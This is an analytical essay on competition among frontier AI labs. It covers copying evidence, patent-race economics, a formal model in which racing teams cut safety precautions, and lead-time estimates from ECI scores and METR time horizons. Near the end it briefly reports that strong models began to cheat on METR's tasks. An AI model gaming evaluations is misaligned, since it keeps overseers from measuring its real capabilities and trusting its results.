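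Similar methods are harder to interpret. DeepSeek and Moonshot arrived at much the same simple recipe, but any two teams might have done so after reading the same papers and finding that the complicated alternatives didn't work. Shared mistakes are better evidence of copying. In December 2024 users noticed that DeepSeek V3 sometimes identified itself as ChatGPT. DeepSeek may have deliberately trained it on ChatGPT's answers, or may only have picked them up from the web, which by then contained many of them. DeepSeek later acknowledged that its web pretraining data contained many answers written by OpenAI models, but denied intentional distillation.

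A lab could prepare better evidence of copying by adding a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in its model's choice of words. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander et al., 2024) showed that a model trained on text containing this pattern picks up a detectable trace of it, even when only 5% of the training text is watermarked.

Shared tools make it harder to say what counts as independent work. Hall reported in *AI helped produce two proofs for the same cryptography problem* that in July 2026 an MIT doctoral student and two cryptographers at the University of California proved the same result using the same OpenAI model in different ways. The model may have given both groups some of the same ideas, so neither needed to know about the other to reach the same result.

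A rival can also speed a lab up just by showing that something is possible, without passing on any method. Suppose a project costs \$100 million and would be worth \$300 million if it worked. A lab that gives it a 20% chance expects \$60 million back and doesn't start. If a rival's success raises that chance to 60%, the expected return is \$180 million and the lab goes ahead. Something like this seems to have happened at Moonshot. Flood Sung, a researcher there, wrote after the release of k1.5 that the company had known for more than a year that long chains of reasoning worked, but had neglected them, mainly because of their cost. After o1-preview, Moonshot made them a priority.

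The clearest example is OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. According to the company's account, quoted in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI heard rumours on 1 September 2026 that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a \$1 million award. It set its agents to work on all the open ones, and they resolved Navier–Stokes on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started.

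The rumours were probably about Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works for Anthropic. They had worked on related problems for most of a year and made a breakthrough on 15 August, but for other fluid equations, including a simpler one without friction. If the rumours were about their work, they were exaggerated, much like the rumour about Anthropic's chatbot that prompted OpenAI to rush out ChatGPT.

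More than a rumour may have reached OpenAI. Buckmaster and Alpöge had put their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI's model had been trained on those sessions or had access to them. He says OpenAI told him that the model hadn't looked up user data, but didn't answer when he asked again about training. If the model was trained on the drafts, the 88 hours would partly reflect copying.

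OpenAI said it started when it did because of the rumours and a sudden improvement in its internal model. The improvement matters more in explaining how the agents finished in four days, since a weaker model would probably have failed even if told that the problem was solvable. Without the rumours, OpenAI might well have tried the same problems a few weeks later.

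## What patent-race models predict and how they have fared

OpenAI set its agents to work on the Millennium problems after hearing that someone had already solved two of them. Since the 1970s, economists have studied such reactions with patent-race models, in which firms spend money to be first to an innovation and the winner takes most of the prize. These models help show how far apart rivals would finish if they didn't react to each other, and when a firm that has fallen behind would keep going.

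### Spending and the number of rivals

In the earliest models each firm decides at the start how much to spend and never reconsiders. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, had each firm make a single payment $x$, which buys a hazard rate $h(x)$ of making the discovery. Leaving out interest, the firm's expected profit is

$$\frac{h(x)}{h(x)+a}\,V - x$$

where $V$ is the prize and $a$ is the sum of the rivals' hazard rates. The fraction is the firm's chance of being first. Another rival raises $a$, so each dollar buys less of a chance and the firm spends less.

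Lee and Wilde (1980), in a reformulation under the same title, changed one assumption. Their firms pay $x$ per year until somebody makes the discovery, which changes the expected profit to

$$\frac{h(x)V - x}{h(x)+a}$$

When a new rival enters, each firm spends more, because delay becomes riskier and a shorter race lowers the total cost of moving fast.

The table compares the two models for a hypothetical \$1 billion prize, assuming that a lab spending $x$ million dollars has a hazard rate of $0.03\sqrt{x}$ a year.

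| Labs | Loury: each pays once | Average wait for the discovery | Lee and Wilde: each pays per year | Average wait for the discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | \$125 million | 18 months | \$100 million | 20 months |
| 3 | \$111 million | 13 months | \$144 million | 11 months |
| 5 | \$80 million | 9 months | \$178 million | 6 months |

In both models, adding labs brings the discovery sooner, but each lab spends less in one model and more in the other. AI labs have both kinds of cost. A lab that has signed a long contract for a data center has to pay for it whatever its rivals do, but it can take researchers off a project the day a rival finishes. So the theory doesn't settle whether a new entrant makes the existing labs spend more.

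Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz, also in 1980, modeled research without luck, where the firm that spends the most is certain to win. Only one firm does any research, because second place is worth nothing, so an outsider would see no race. But the threat of entry still forces that firm to spend nearly as much as the prize is worth. Several labs have stayed at the AI frontier for years, so either luck matters a good deal or second place is worth something.

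### The gap between first and second

In Loury's model and in Lee and Wilde's, a lab that has worked for a year without success is no more likely to succeed tomorrow than one that has just started. Economists call such a race memoryless. The assumption is unrealistic, but it simplifies calculating how far apart rivals would finish.

Suppose $n$ labs are trying to reach a capability and each has hazard rate $h$. The chance that one of them gets there in a short time $dt$ is $nh\,dt$, so the average wait for the first is $1/(nh)$. At that moment $n-1$ labs are still working. Their past work doesn't count, so each still has hazard rate $h$, and the average further wait for the second lab is

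$$E[\text{gap}] = \frac{1}{(n-1)h}$$

If each lab makes one advance every four months on average, $h$ is 3 per year. (OpenAI took about four months to get from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 Pro, a gain of five ECI points.) The average gap is then $1/(2 \times 3)$ of a year, or two months, for three labs and $1/(4 \times 3)$ of a year, or one month, for five.

| | Three labs | Five labs |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap between first and second | 2 months | 1 month |
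| Chance that the gap is at most two days | 3% | 6% |
| Chance that it is at most a week | 11% | 21% |
| Chance that it is at most a month | 39% | 63% |
| Average gap between first and last | 6 months | 8 months |

In this calculation, no lab knows about the others or responds to them, so gaps of a month or two are weak evidence of racing. The last row also shows that it is easy to overestimate how close a field is by looking only at the top two.

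The formula also gives the average time the world would wait for the capability if the first lab kept its result to itself.

Epoch AI's ECI scores allow a crude comparison with the formula, which gives a gap of two months for three labs. GPT-5 reached 150 on 7 August 2025, and Gemini 3 Pro passed that level 103 days later. GPT-5.2 Pro reached 155, and Claude Opus 4.7 followed after 126 days, or 56 days if Claude Opus 4.6 is counted despite falling 0.02 points short. GPT-5.5 Pro was the first model above 160, and Claude Fable 5 followed after 47 days. The average gap is 92 or 69 days, somewhat longer than the formula gives. Three gaps are far too few to show a real difference, and release dates include each company's deployment lag.

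Real training projects have fairly predictable lengths, which narrows the gap between first and second if the labs start together. If each lab takes between three and five months, with every length in that range equally likely, the average gap is about 15 days for three labs and 10 for five. A common starting signal, such as a new generation of chips, could therefore bring labs much closer together than the memoryless formula suggests. Differences between labs widen the gap. If one of three labs has a hazard rate of 6 per year and the others have 1.5 each, the average gap grows from 2 months to 3.2.

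### When a small lead ends the race

A memoryless race isn't really a race, because "no firm can ever pull ahead", as Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983) put it in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*. In their model, a firm's hazard rate rises with its experience, meaning the total time it has spent on research. In the first example, one firm starts earlier and neither can speed up. Research would be profitable for one firm working alone, but if two firms carried on to the end, both would expect to lose money.

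The firm that starts second then gives up immediately, however small its rival's head start. If both continued, they would gain experience at the same rate, so the leader would stay ahead and be the first to reach the point where it would rather finish than quit, whatever the other does. The follower would then expect a loss and quit. Because it can foresee this, it saves its money and quits at the start, even though it could have won by luck if it had stayed. Economists call this ε-preemption, after the mathematical symbol for an arbitrarily small quantity.

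The race continues if the follower can leapfrog, meaning that it can overtake the leader in experience or progress as well as hope for a lucky discovery. Fudenberg and colleagues described two ways a follower could leapfrog.

A follower can overtake the leader if research has stages, so that firms need a preliminary invention before they can develop the product. A follower that makes this invention first immediately takes the lead. If it does so early enough, the former leader drops out. If it does so later, the former leader has built up too much experience to quit, and both firms keep racing. A breakthrough is therefore worth less to the follower the longer it takes.

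The other way is to catch up unseen. In this example, two firms choose their effort each period without knowing the other's choice. The prize is \$100 million. Moving one step towards it costs \$5 million, and moving two steps at once costs \$15 million. The leader needs one more step and the follower needs two. If both finish in the same period, the one that has taken more steps wins, and a coin toss decides a tie.

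If the leader always took the cheap single step, the follower would pay for two, tie, and have an even chance of winning \$100 million. If the leader always took two steps, the follower couldn't win and would quit, and the leader would have wasted \$10 million. In equilibrium, both firms therefore randomize. The leader takes two steps 70% of the time, and the follower quits 80% of the time. The follower ties 6% of the time and wins 3% of the time. If the firms were level, both would pay for two steps. A follower two or more steps behind always quits.

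The result depends on how long a firm can hide its progress. If firms learn of each other's moves twice as often, the follower drops out at half the gap, and if they learn instantly, any lead ends the race. AI labs can hide much of their progress because they often have a model for weeks before releasing it. A rival that sees only released models can't tell that it has lost, which gives it one reason to keep racing.

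### Effort when rivals are close

A firm whose lead settles the race no longer has to hurry to beat its rival. In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, Harris and Vickers (1985) found that the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival, and that competition affects its behavior in the first stage at most.

Adding luck to the models makes the race last longer. In *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), Harris and Vickers found that the leader works harder than the follower, and that efforts rise as the gap between them narrows. In *Dynamic R&D Competition* (1987), Grossman and Shapiro found much the same for a two-stage race, in which both competitors increase their efforts if the follower catches up.

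A small worked example shows the size of the effect. Two labs each need two breakthroughs in succession, and only the first to make both wins anything. Each lab's chance of a breakthrough at any moment is proportional to its effort, and its costs rise with the square of that effort. The results below assume that each lab chooses its best response to the other, with effort scaled to equal 100 at the start.

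| Position | Leader's effort | Follower's effort |
|---|---|---|
| Level, both need two breakthroughs | 100 | 100 |
| One lab is ahead by a breakthrough | 106 | 70 |
| Level again, both need one | 186 | 186 |

The follower eases off because even a success would only bring it level. Its chance of winning is 20%, compared with 25% if both labs worked equally hard, so the leader tends to pull further ahead. Economists call this increasing dominance. If the follower catches up, each lab is one breakthrough from winning the whole prize, and effort nearly doubles.

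On this theory, near-simultaneous releases would suggest that labs are working as hard as they can. Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, disputed the theory, arguing that competition isn't necessarily fiercest when firms are level. In his model, firms build up a stock of knowledge that keeps contributing to the chance of discovery even if they stop spending. A firm with a large stock therefore cuts its current effort, and as the race goes on the follower ends up working harder than the leader.

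One of Doraszelski's examples is the race to sequence the human genome. In 1998 Celera Genomics challenged the publicly funded Human Genome Project, which then sped up its work and moved its target date from 2005 to 2003. Celera started as the underdog but completed a draft in 2000, ahead of the public project. Neither side gave up when it fell behind, and OpenAI's "code red" after Gemini 3 looks similar.

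But which competitor works harder depends on the assumptions. In Doraszelski's own model, the follower can work less than the leader early in the race if knowledge brings increasing returns. A lab working harder after falling behind would be evidence against increasing dominance, but to observe this, researchers would need to know the lab's spending on each project, which labs don't publish.

### Drugs and disk drives

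Drug companies do keep such records, and textbooks often use the industry as their example of a patent race. *Racing To Invest?* (Cockburn and Henderson, 1994) uses confidential figures from ten large drug companies on each research program, such as the search for a particular class of blood-pressure drug, over more than 17 years. The companies, half American and half European, did about a quarter of the world's pharmaceutical research. *Racing to Invest – Patent Races in Pharmaceutical Research?* (Cockburn, 1999), a chapter in an Office of Health Economics volume on risk and return, describes the work for a general audience.

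He compared a simple patent race to the Klondike gold rush, where a find draws everyone to the same place and each nugget one prospector takes leaves fewer for the rest. For drug research, this model predicts that rival companies' spending will rise together and that one company's success will make the others less productive.

The data fit neither prediction. A company's spending on a program in one year depended almost entirely on its spending the year before. Cockburn and Henderson tracked the 100 most cited life-science papers each year to identify new scientific discoveries that might affect every company. After allowing for these and other shared causes, they found little or no link with rivals' spending. Contrary to the second prediction, a company whose rivals were 10% more productive than average was itself about 2% more productive, measured in important patents per research dollar.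 Companies evidently gained more by learning from rivals' results than they lost when rivals used up research opportunities.

Cockburn was careful about how much this disproves. If one firm has a large head start, a sensible rival gives up instead of matching its spending, so the two firms' budgets would show no link even though each was reacting to the other. The sample had only ten firms and covered drug discovery but not the expensive clinical trials that follow, where firms might compete differently. The results weigh most against the simplest racing model, in which firms match each other's spending until they have spent as much as the prize is worth.

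The study's method also shows why racing is hard to identify in AI. The big labs all increased their spending after ChatGPT, which looks like racing. But they might have done the same if each had simply concluded from the news that the market was large. Cockburn and Henderson could separate the two explanations only because they had data on many programs in each company.

The disk drive industry fits a race model better. Lerner (1997), in *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race*, found that companies behind the industry leader innovated more than the leader did, after controlling for technological opportunity, access to finance and firm turnover. The effect was weaker when companies made drives for their own computers or when many new firms were entering. Rivalry between particular firms should matter less in those situations, so the pattern is harder to attribute to something unrelated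 to competition.

Lerner's finding contradicts increasing dominance but agrees with an older argument by Jennifer Reinganum. She argued that a follower has more to gain than the leader from inventing a better product, because the leader's new product would partly replace its own sales.

*Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (Igami, 2013) examines why established disk drive makers adopted the next generation of drives later than newcomers between 1981 and 1998, despite having strong reasons to move first and a large cost advantage. It attributes at least 51% of the delay to the wish to protect existing sales. So a leader may slow down even when it knows that a rival is coming, and a follower may overtake it without either having raced very hard.

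Gilbert (2006), in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, surveyed the theory and concluded that, in general, competition strengthens the incentive to innovate when the innovator gets exclusive rights and weakens it when others can use the innovation too. He found some support in the data. AI labs have exclusive rights to their own models but cannot stop rivals from building equally good ones, which puts them closer to the second case.

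### Leapfrogging among AI labs

Frontier AI is poorly described as a race that a small lead settles. The top model on the ECI changes often, though the leading company changes less often. OpenAI's released models led from 7 August 2025 to 9 June 2026, except for 23 days in November and December when Google's Gemini 3 Pro was ahead, and then Anthropic took the lead with Claude Fable 5. Google and Anthropic kept competing throughout those ten months, whereas ε-preemption predicts that they would have dropped out.

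These changes of leader fit leapfrogging, and the two mechanisms that Fudenberg and colleagues described are both plausible in AI. Labs hide their progress for weeks or months, and research comes in stages, so a lab can overtake a rival that has a better base model when a new stage begins, as with reasoning models. But the leading scores are so close that some changes of leader may be noise, and nobody outside the labs knows who led in unreleased models.

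The models also predict that firms far behind drop out, and this prediction has held up better. In 2024, three start-ups that had trained their own large models each lost founders and much of their research staff to a bigger company: Inflection to Microsoft, Adept to Amazon and Character.AI to Google. Studying only the labs at the frontier leaves out such firms and makes staying in the race look easier than it is. A lack of money could equally explain these departures, though in practice it is hard to separate from being behind.

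Classic patent-race models have a single prize, but AI labs compete for a new one every few months, which helps to explain why nearly level labs stay in the race. A lab that loses one round keeps its staff, chips, customers and most of what it learned for the next. Giving up a round would save little and leave the lab further behind in the next one.

The runner-up also earns money. Anthropic and OpenAI both have large businesses, although at most one of them can have the best model at a time. This undermines the condition that produced ε-preemption, that research wouldn't be profitable for two firms. It also weakens the incentive to hurry. If the winner of a one-breakthrough race gets $V$ and the loser gets $L$, and costs rise with the square of effort as before, each lab's effort is proportional to $V - L$. If $L$ is 80% of $V$, effort is a fifth of what it would be if the loser got nothing.

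Labs nevertheless spend enormous sums. Much of the money may go on having a good product, which a lab needs whether or not it comes first. Or labs may expect a far larger prize later, such as AI that can do most research by itself, and treat today's models as steps towards it. In that case, the classic patent-race models would apply better to the later race than to the releases outsiders can see. How hard labs would resist a slowdown depends a great deal on which explanation is right, and spending figures alone aren't enough to tell.

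Followers also learn from leaders, as Moonshot did from o1-preview. The memoryless formula assumes that a rival's success doesn't change a lab's hazard rate. If the first success instead doubles the other labs' hazard rates, the average gap halves, from two months to one for three labs. The effect was much smaller for the drug companies, which gained 2% from their rivals' success, but AI labs can buy access to a rival's finished product and study it, which drug researchers can't do with an experiment in progress. Close finishes could therefore reflect learning, and a follower that is always one month behind might have taken much longer by itself.

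### From patent races to AI safety

In the classic models, only the firm that moves faster bears the cost of its speed. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) was the first formal model of a race that creates a danger everyone shares. It was written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and published in *AI & Society* in 2016. The model draws more on the general idea of a race than on the economists' models, and none of its seven references is a patent-race paper. It does not model the passage of time or include a hazard rate.

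Each of $n$ teams draws a capability $c$ at random between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest $c - s$ builds the first powerful AI. The AI works with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster and $1 - e$ if another team wins safely. Here $e$ is the teams' enmity, which ranges from 0, where they don't mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

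Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Cutting safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$ raises a team's chance of winning by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning instead of losing is worth $se$. The cut also makes a disaster more likely by $\varepsilon$ if the team wins, which it does with probability $1/n$. The gain and the loss balance when

$$s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

or at complete safety if that number is above 1. More teams mean less safety because each is less likely to win, and so less likely to suffer the consequences of its own shortcuts.

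The paper repeats the calculation for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table applies the paper's formulas to full enmity ($e = 1$) with $\mu = 2$, so dropping every precaution is worth half the range of capability.

| Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

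The chance of a disaster rises with the number of teams and, in a result the paper describes as surprising, with the amount of information they have. When teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, a weak team can't tell that it needs to gamble. When everyone knows everything, the strongest team always wins, and it takes only as much care as its lead over the second team allows. Its safety level is the lead divided by the enmity, so with an enmity of 1, the maximum, a lead of 0.1 gives a safety level of 0.1 and a 90% chance of disaster. The model therefore predicts the most danger when two teams are nearly tied and both know it.

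Both results have exceptions. If teams know only their own capability, and capability matters much more than risk-taking, adding teams makes the race safer. With enmity $e = 0.5$ and $\mu = 6$, the chance of disaster is 2.1% for two teams and 0.5% for five. Only weak teams cut corners here, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. When enmity and $\mu$ are both low, a race can be safer if teams know one another's capabilities than if each knows only its own, though it is safest if they know no one's, including their own.

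"Racing to the Precipice" (2013) described ignorance about capabilities as close to the real situation, since research groups knew their own resources but not how hard AI was to build. Public leaderboards have since made the labs' relative positions much easier to see, though deployment lags still hide some of the picture. If the paper's model is right, this visibility makes the race more dangerous, and secrecy about capabilities would be safer. But the paper also noted that secrecy can destroy the trust teams need to agree on precautions.

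In the model, teams compete once and choose a safety level once, and the losers earn nothing of their own. Labs, by contrast, sell AI models to customers who care about reliability, and they can change course when they see danger, as OpenAI did when it delayed Astra. A lab that expects to compete again next year also has more to lose from a disaster than a team in a one-off contest. Drew Fudenberg, who co-wrote the 1983 analysis of leapfrogging, and Andrew Koh have since modeled firms that earn continuing profits, share a risk of disaster, and can speed up or pause at any time (*Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh, 2026).

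## How long a leading model stays ahead

In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, how much care the leading team takes depends on how far ahead it is. Outsiders can't observe that lead, so they tend to look at how long each AI model stays at the top of a public ranking.

### Reigns since GPT-4

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) announced an analysis of how long each leading model stayed on top of the ECI. GPT-4 led for 352 days, from its release on 14 March 2023 until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it on 29 February 2024. Epoch AI counted 17 leading models between then and June 2026, which led for a median of about seven weeks. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 led the longest of these, at 98 days.

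Later results haven't changed the typical figure. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gave GPT-6 Astra an ECI of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. Fable 5.1 had come out two days before Astra, so it led for two days. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 then set a record of 174 in November, five points above Astra.

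| Model | Took the top place | Days there |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 61 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 October 2025 | 42 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 56 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 28 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 49 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | 47 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 84 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | 2 |
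| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 67 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | at least 8 |

The ten completed periods in the lead have a median length of 48 days. Two of them are debatable. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, scored 162, about the same as Fable 5, and may have passed it. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Opus 5.5 shared the top place with Astra in October.

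A model's lead ends when any other model scores higher, including one from the same company. OpenAI's o1-mini and o1 led one after the other for a total of 194 days. No Anthropic model led from September 2024, when Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost first place, until Fable 5 was released 21 months later. ProPakistani reported Fable 5's score as Anthropic's return to first place. Anthropic was never close to 21 months behind the leading model during that time.

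### Two equal labs taking turns

Suppose labs A and B are always equally capable, and both improve by 15 ECI points a year, or 1.25 points a month. A releases a model every January, May and September, and B every March, July and November. Each new model is 2.5 points better than the other lab's latest because it is two months newer, and it leads until the other lab's next release two months later. The ranking therefore always makes one lab look two months ahead, although the two are equally capable.

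Now suppose A is ahead by $L$ months. Each of its releases beats B's latest model by $2 + L$ months of progress, and each of B's releases beats A's latest by $2 - L$ months. As long as $L$ is less than 2, B still takes the top place with every release, and each model still leads for two months. If $L$ is more than 2, B never leads. So when each model leads for two months, either lab could be ahead by anything from zero to almost two months.

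The margins by which models win are more informative than how long they stay ahead. If A is one month ahead, its models win by 3.75 points and B's by 1.25. Half the difference, 1.25 points, is A's one-month lead. Averaging the gap between the two labs' best released models over time gives the same answer.

On the scores behind Epoch AI's July analysis, OpenAI's best released model was on average 3.7 points above Anthropic's from 7 August 2025 to 9 June 2026, or about three months of progress. Anthropic never took first place in those ten months, even though the average gap was that small.

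Release frequency also affects how long a developer leads. If A released a model every month and B still released one every four months, halfway between two of A's releases, A would lead seven-eighths of the time without being any more capable.

### How precise the scores are

The order of the top two models can change when Epoch AI recalculates the ECI. In June 2026, Epoch AI announced Fable 5 as the new leader, with 161 points to GPT-5.5 Pro's 160. In its July analysis, Epoch AI described GPT-5.5 Pro as the current leader. Its score was 161.29 to Fable 5's 161.00. By September, Fable 5 was back in the lead by 0.77 points. On the July scores, GPT-5.5 Pro had led for at least 77 days instead of 47, and Fable 5 had never led.

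The July scores have uncertainty intervals of 158.43 to 170.30 for GPT-5.5 Pro and 158.16 to 169.22 for Fable 5. Each interval is 11 to 12 points wide. That is about nine months of progress at 15 points a year, far longer than a seven-week lead.

But this overstates the uncertainty about which of two models is better. Some of the error comes from judging how hard each benchmark is. That error raises or lowers the scores of all the top models together, so it has little effect on which one ranks higher.

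In November 2026 Epoch AI switched the ECI to a Bayesian method that allows direct comparisons between models (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*). Bogaart and colleagues estimate a 99% probability that Astra is more capable than Fable 5.1 and a 72% probability that it is more capable than Opus 5.5. Astra scored roughly three points above Fable 5.1, so if the errors follow a bell curve, the 99% figure implies a standard deviation of about 1.3 points for the difference. The 90% range would then be about plus or minus two points, or less than two months of progress. A four-month lead would show up clearly on the ECI, but a lead of a few weeks would not.

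The new method also has a problem, because its estimates depend on how perfect scores are capped. In the ECI formula, a model scores exactly 100% on a benchmark only if its capability is infinite, so a perfect score has to be replaced with a slightly lower one. On a single benchmark, a cap of 99% puts the model $4.6/\alpha_b$ points above the benchmark's difficulty, while a cap of 99.9% puts it $6.9/\alpha_b$ points above. Tim H (2026) made this criticism a week after the change, in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. The choice of cap matters most for the leading models, which have the most scores close to 100%.

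### How fast the frontier is moving

Converting a gap in points into months also requires the rate of progress, which may have risen. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026, 459 days later. That is 19 points a year, compared with about 15 on the earlier trend.

This isn't strong evidence that progress has sped up. Bogaart and colleagues noted that Fable 5.2 was above the trend for reasoning models but cautioned that it was a single data point. Recalculation also raised Astra's score from 166 in September to 169 in November, which alone increases the growth rate between GPT-5 and Astra from 15 to 18 points a year. The frontier had already risen by about 18 points a year between Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and GPT-5.

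Better evidence comes from METR, a research group that tests what AI models can do. Its staff worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the figures. On Anthropic's own version of the ECI, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (plausible range 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

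If the earlier rate was 15 points a year, 1.4 times that is 21 and 1.9 times is 29.

| Growth in points a year | Length of an 11-point interval | Fable 5.2's five-point margin over Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 8.8 months | 4.0 months |
| 19 | 6.9 months | 3.2 months |
| 21 | 6.3 months | 2.9 months |
| 29 | 4.6 months | 2.1 months |

The labs may also be moving at different speeds. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread that began in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist responded to METR's report by arguing that each lab had sped up only once. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025, which let it catch up and take the lead. On this reading, Anthropic adopted a large improvement about a year after OpenAI did, and its recent acceleration needn't come from AI speeding up research. METR thinks AI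 probably accounts for most of that acceleration.

When labs improve at different rates, the length of a lead in months depends on which lab's rate is used to measure it. Suppose labs A and B start level, and A gains 29 points a year while B gains 15. After six months, A is seven points ahead. A passed B's current level 2.9 months ago, but B will need 5.6 months to reach A's current level. The longer figure is the right one for estimating how long B would take to catch up if A stopped improving.

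### Open-weight and Chinese models

Catch-up times are easier to measure for followers that are clearly behind, such as open-weight models. Developers of these models publish the trained parameters, so anyone with enough hardware can run them. Recently, most of the best ones have come from Chinese companies. Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were an average of four months behind the frontier between January and May 2026. Its estimated average for January 2023 to October 2025 was three months.

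For each day, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and looked for the most recent date when the frontier was not significantly better. To test significance, it recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark scores. An open-weight model counted as matching an older frontier model if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. This rule favors the open-weight model, and noisier scores make the lag look shorter. When Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model to have the higher central estimate, the average lag grew to six months.

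The average gap was 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. At 15 points a year, that gap is 6.4 months, which agrees with the stricter rule.

GLM-5.1, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 7 April 2026, shows how much the choice of method matters. Its ECI in the July scores was 150.67, just above GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro. The frontier model when it was released was GPT-5.4 Pro, with 157.91.

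| Way of measuring the gap | Result |
|---|---|
| Time from GPT-5's release until GLM-5.1 matched it | 8.0 months |
| Gap in points, divided by 15 points a year | 5.8 months |
| Time since the frontier first passed GLM-5.1's score, with Gemini 3 Pro | 4.6 months |
| The same, treating Gemini 3 Pro as too close to call | 3.8 months |

The results differ so much because the frontier moves in steps. After GPT-5, the top score hardly rose for more than three months, so a model that matched GPT-5 was almost level with every leading model before Gemini 3 Pro. In Epoch AI's May scores, GLM-5.1 had 149.94, just short of GPT-5's 150. A change of 0.7 points increased the time since the frontier passed GLM-5.1's score from 4.6 months to 8.0.

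Not all Chinese models are open-weight. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, which customers can use only through Alibaba's servers, scored 153.19 in May 2026. Gemini 3 Pro, then six months old, scored slightly higher.

These measured gaps may understate the real ones. Epoch AI pointed out that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't see, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to public ones. When Artificial Analysis revised its index in October 2026 so that tests with private questions or answers made up 60% of it, the gap between the best closed and open-weight models grew from 3 points to 12. The firm also changed several of the tests, so privacy may not explain the whole increase.

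The gap also depends on the subject. Mantell and Stewart reported that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. The ranking of the leading labs varies by subject too. Lee found that Astra led Fable 5.1 by two points overall but trailed it by three in software engineering, 164 to 167, so OpenAI and Anthropic could each claim a lead of about two months.

### A second measure

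METR publishes a different measure, the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that a model completes half of the time. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists horizons from early 2026 of about 12.0 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, 5.9 hours for GPT-5.2 and 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5.

Horizons grow by multiplication, so a ratio between two models corresponds to a number of months. If horizons grow by a factor of $g$ a year, the gap between horizons $H_1$ and $H_2$ is

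$$12 \times \frac{\ln(H_1/H_2)}{\ln g} \text{ months}$$

The essay *METR Time Horizons* estimates that $g$ is now about 10, up from about 3 before 2024. With $g = 10$, Opus 4.6 was 3.7 months ahead of GPT-5.2 on time horizon, but only 1.8 points, or 1.4 months, ahead on the ECI. Opus 4.6 was released 56 days after GPT-5.2, so the ECI gap is roughly what two equal labs would produce, while the time horizon gap suggests that Anthropic had moved ahead. One likely reason for the difference is that METR's tasks are mostly in software, Anthropic's strongest subject.

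Time horizons have become less useful for comparing the leading models. Metavert notes that later in 2026 the strongest models began to exceed the range of METR's tasks or to cheat on them. A test cannot show how far apart two models are when both exceed its range. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

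The horizons may also be much too long. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates based on METR's benchmark with OpenAI's and Google's data on real work inside the companies. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the benchmark estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. If every model's horizon were too long by the same factor, the ratios between models wouldn't change, and neither would the gaps in months. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. With slower growth, the same ratio means a longer gap. At $g = 3$, Opus 4.6's lead over GPT-5.2 would be 7.8 months.

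### What the labs haven't released

Every figure so far, apart from those from inside Anthropic, describes released models and so leaves out the time between finishing a model and releasing it. That time can matter a lot. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and Claude 3 Opus passed it 352 days after GPT-4's release. Anthropic therefore took about 18 months to catch up, minus however long it held Claude 3 Opus before release.

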